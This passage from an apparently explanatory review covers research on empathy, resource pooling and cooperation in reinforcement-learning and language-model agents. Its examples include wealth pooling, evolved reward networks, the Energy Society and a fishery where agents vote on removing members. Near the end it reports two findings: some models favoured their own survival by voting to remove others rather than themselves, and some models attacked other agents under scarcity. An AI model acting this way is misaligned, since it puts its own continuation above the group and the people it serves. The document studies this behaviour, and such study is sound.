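| Cognitive empathy | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full empathy | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

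A partner that starts at its set point and never eats would reach −1 after about 333 steps. The possessors with cognitive empathy therefore kept their partners alive barely longer than if they had done nothing. With affective or full empathy and a trained decoder, the pair survived at least six times as long.

Surprisingly, even an untrained decoder helped in the grid, though not in the food-sharing environment. Yoshida and Man suggest that the grid's continuous energy levels may be responsible. Perhaps a random decoder's output sometimes happens to rise as the partner gets hungrier, which would be enough to make feeding rewarding. Training the decoder clearly improved survival under full empathy, but the improvement under affective empathy is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

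The decoder relies on the partner being similar to the possessor, as do agents that judge others by their own reward model. If the partner expressed hunger differently or had another set point, the possessor would misread its needs. The partner also can't control its expression, so these experiments don't test whether it would exaggerate its hunger to get more food.

### Sharing for selfish reasons

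Agents can also benefit from sharing without caring about one another. Suppose each round multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Over many rounds, a lone agent's wealth almost certainly shrinks by about 5% per round, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Average wealth across all possible outcomes still grows by 5% per round, since the two multipliers average 1.05, but only because a few extremely lucky agents become very rich.

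Yaari and Solomon (2008), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, studied what happens when N agents pool their wealth after every round and divide it equally. If wealth is multiplied by a with probability p and by b otherwise, the long-run growth rate is

r_N = Σ (probability of k wins) · ln[(k · a + (N − k) · b) / N]

The sum runs over every possible number of wins, from 0 to N. For two agents in the example, it is

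¼ · ln 1.5 + ½ · ln 1.05 + ¼ · ln 0.6 = −0.002

Pooling helps because one agent's win often offsets another's loss. The table gives the results for larger groups as well.

| Number of agents pooling | Growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | 0.005 |
| 2 | −0.2% | 0.82 |
| 3 | +1.6% | 4.8 |
| 10 | +4.0% | 51 |
| Unlimited | +5.0% | about 130 |

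When agents share everything, two still lose a little wealth, and adding a third makes the group's wealth grow. Growth is also possible if each agent shares only a fraction of the difference between its own wealth and the group's average, and larger groups need a smaller fraction.

Within a single round, however, pooling looks like a sacrifice for the winner. If A and B each start with 1, and A wins while B loses, pooling moves 0.45 from A to B. If A considered only that round, it would need a λ of at least 1 to agree. A selfish agent benefits from pooling only because it expects to receive transfers in other rounds.

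To gain from pooling, an agent also has to care about long-run growth. Expected wealth rises by 5% per round with or without pooling, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent whose reward is its wealth would gain nothing from it. The agent would gain if its reward were the logarithm of its wealth, or if it died when its wealth fell below some level.

Caution can partly replace sharing. If a lone agent stakes only a quarter of its wealth each round, its wealth grows by about 0.6% per round, though three agents that pool everything still do better. Yaari and Solomon show that sharing also protects agents that don't know the odds and might stake too much.

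One argument is that selfish agents have no reason to leave the pool. If one agent left a group of three, the other two would shrink, and the one that left would shrink even faster. In a larger group, the remaining agents may still grow after one leaves, but more slowly than groups without defectors, which puts them at a disadvantage if resources are limited. The argument is weaker for an agent that stays in the pool but hides its winnings. It would exploit the others by taking a share after each loss and contributing little after each win.

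Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, make the same case for wealth that fluctuates continuously. They suggest that pooling could explain cooperation among organisms too simple to benefit from dividing up tasks. But the argument depends on multiplicative growth. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) notes that it has limitations where gains are additive or where resources or space restrict growth. Gains are additive in Yoshida and Man's grid, where each meal adds 0.1 to an agent's energy however much it already has.

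### When does selection favour concern?

Concern for others can benefit a group of agents and still disappear if selfish agents leave more copies of themselves. Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), using the games Clean Up and Harvest. They gave each agent a small reward network that computes an extra reward for the agent from every player's recent rewards. Depending on its settings, the network can make an agent kind, hostile or averse to inequality. The agents learned how to act through reinforcement learning, while the reward networks evolved through copying and mutation.

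| How reward networks evolved | Who played together | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward network | Random agents | Total of about 0 | Total of about 400 |
| Each by its own agent's return | Random agents | No better | Moderately better |
| Each by its own agent's return | Agents of similar cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five players, by the group's return | Random agents | Very high | Very high |

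When partners are random, an agent that cleans the river provides food for selfish agents, which then earn higher returns and spread. Concern for others evolved when cooperators were mostly matched with other cooperators, because the benefits then went to cooperators. Matching agents this way had no effect unless the agents also had a reward network.

In the last row, selection favoured reward networks that raised the group's total reward. These shared networks did about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand. The result shows that evolution can find a suitable motivation when researchers select for group reward, but not that concern for others benefits the individual.

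The two games also produced different motivations. In Clean Up, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. Harvest seemed to require something more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too many apples. In both games, agents had access to one another's true rewards.

### Does scarcity favour cooperators?

In some models, harsh conditions help cooperators to survive. *Altruism in populations at the extinction transition* (Klemm and Khalil, 2020) models cooperators and defectors on a grid. A cooperator lowers its neighbours' death rates but raises its own. In one of the main examples, it adds 0.25 to its own death rate for each unit it removes from a neighbour's. This trade would be worthwhile for an agent with λ above 0.25.

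As the basic death rate rises, at first only defectors survive, then both defectors and cooperators, then only cooperators, and finally neither. While both survive, the total population grows as the death rate rises, because cooperators increase by more than defectors decline. When the population is near extinction, cooperators take over whenever the benefit of helping is greater than the loss to the helper.

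The survival benefit of caring about others depends on agents interacting only with their neighbours. Offspring appear next to their parents, so cooperators tend to live beside other cooperators. If all agents interact with each other, stable cooperation disappears.

*Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) found a different mechanism that works without neighbourhoods. Each agent holds either one unit of food or none. Defectors with food attack random agents to steal theirs, and lose their own unit with probability q in each attack. Cooperators never attack. An agent with food divides in two when it receives another unit from the environment.

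When food is plentiful, defectors take over. Cooperators survive alongside them if the ratio of the attack rate to the environment's food supply rate exceeds roughly 1/q³. With q = 0.5, the exact threshold is about 7.6. Scarcity helps cooperators because fewer defectors have the food they need to attack.

The conditions are fairly strict. Something other than food, such as space, has to keep the population constant, and attackers have to lose a lot by attacking. At q = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 1,000. The "cooperators" don't help other agents, so this model only explains how harmless agents survive.

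*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang et al., 2025) simulated selection among hunter-gatherers controlled by language models. The researchers instructed each agent to care about itself alone, its family, those who cared in return, or everyone, and children inherited their parents' type. Over 20 runs in four settings, the agents that cared about everyone or about those who reciprocated survived most reliably, while selfish agents did badly.

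Part of this result comes from how Zhou and colleagues defined selfishness. Selfish agents had children but didn't look after them, although newborns start with very little health and usually need a parent to share food. A selfish agent that fed its children would have been a fairer comparison, but they would have classed it as caring about its family.

### The Energy Society

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five language models each have a store of energy and lose some for every token they generate. They regain energy by answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. A model that runs out becomes inactive until another donates energy to it. Three of the models are small, with about 4 billion parameters each. The other two have 8 and 9 billion, lose up to 1.5 times as much energy per token, and tend to generate more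 tokens.

Each model is instructed to maximise its own energy in the competitive setting (λ = 0) and everyone's total energy in the cooperative setting (λ = 1). The models can see one another's energy, so they don't have to infer it. Each run lasts 30 rounds, and the table shows the average number of active rounds over five runs of the standard version.

| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | Share of actions spent donating when cooperative |
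|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (small) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Agent 2 (small) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Agent 3 (small) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Agent 4 (8 billion) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Agent 5 (9 billion) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No model donated in the competitive setting. In the cooperative setting, almost all donations went to the two larger models, which stayed active longer as a result. But the smaller ones lost much of what the larger ones gained. Altogether, the five models were active for 112 rounds instead of 109, a negligible difference given how much the runs varied.

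The donations didn't serve the stated objective very well either. In the cooperative setting, agent 5 gained only 0.36 units of energy for each unit it spent, so most of the energy given to it was lost. The donors weighted the group's total correctly but seem to have overestimated how much an active agent 5 would add to it.

Hansen and colleagues then changed one rule at a time. The smaller and larger models' combined active rounds show when cooperation helped.

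| Version | Small models, competitive → cooperative | Large models, competitive → cooperative | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.0 → 82.6 | 19.2 → 29.6 | 109.2 → 112.2 |
| Half as many questions | 90.0 → 83.8 | 16.4 → 23.8 | 106.4 → 107.6 |
| No memory of past rounds | 89.4 → 79.8 | 27.8 → 35.8 | 117.2 → 115.6 |
| No discussion between models | 90.0 → 89.2 | 42.8 → 53.6 | 132.8 → 142.8 |
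| Same price per token for all | 90.0 → 90.0 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 150.0 → 150.0 |

Cooperation was most useful without discussion, because discussion uses energy. Removing it left the smaller models with more energy to donate, so they could keep the larger ones active with almost no loss to their own survival. When every model used the same amount of energy per token, none ran out, and none donated even in the cooperative setting.

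The scarcity experiment, with 6 questions per round instead of 12, didn't cause the collapse the researchers had expected. The smaller competitive models still survived every round, possibly because models spend less energy choosing from a shorter list. When cooperating, two of the smaller models earned more energy than they spent, which they hadn't done in the standard version. But agent 1 continued to donate heavily and ran out of energy at least once in three of its five runs.

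Other simulations of language models under scarcity have had mixed results. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food agents needed per turn. Agents made 11 or 12 trades when they needed little food, 29 at a medium level and 8 at a high one. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure is best for cooperation, but the game at the high level lasted only 20 turns instead of 60, so agents traded almost as often per turn as at the medium level. Most settings also had only one run. According to Pasichnyk's summary of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), some models attacked others more than 80% of the time under scarcity, even though agents had no explicit instruction to survive.

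### When helping shortens the helper's life

A helper's own survival suffers most when there isn't enough for everyone. In the Energy Society, agents 1 and 3 never ran out of energy while competing, but ran out in 40% and 20% of runs while cooperating. Sanyal's possessor also ended with less energy after helping. In a version where it had to carry food along a corridor, helping lowered its final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised its partner's from 0.02 to 0.27.

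Greater concern doesn't always lead to a rescue. When Sanyal's agents used little energy, a λ of 0.25 was enough for the possessor to bring its partner food. When they used more energy and food provided less, the possessor never helped within the time available, even with λ as high as 1.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies groups that might have to lose a member to survive. Five language-model agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish per round. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 fish, enough for only four agents. The agents can write laws as short programs, including laws that remove a member, and vote on them.

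Suppose all five would starve after 8 rounds, whereas four could survive all 12. An agent that leaves at the start gives up 8 rounds, and the others gain 4 each, or 16 in total, so leaving is worthwhile if λ exceeds 0.5. Waiting until round 4 would halve the sacrifice, but by then the fish might be unable to recover. In Rehm's runs, the group avoided starvation in all seven cases where the first removal came by round 2, but in only one of six where it came in round 6 or later. Rehm treats this as only suggestive, because groups that act early may be healthier to begin with.

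The agents often proposed removing someone but rarely agreed to it. Across all versions of the fishery, proposals whose preview named the member to be removed passed only 1.6% of the time. Most models were also less willing to remove themselves than to remove another agent. For example, Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would remove another agent and 3% of the time when they would remove Qwen itself.

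This reluctance varied with the wording of the instructions, so it did not show a fixed level of concern. In a separate test with the same law and situation, changing one sentence in the instructions raised support for the agent's own removal from 2.5% to 91%. An observer's estimates of λ from these votes would therefore vary widely.

Starting the group with 100 units in a shared treasury reduced the need for sacrifice. The agents rarely proposed removing anyone and instead passed laws to redistribute the reserve. All five survived to the end in 10 of 40 runs. When agents had no reserve but could reason for longer before proposing and voting, the group avoided starvation in 11 of 40 runs, always by removing at least one member.
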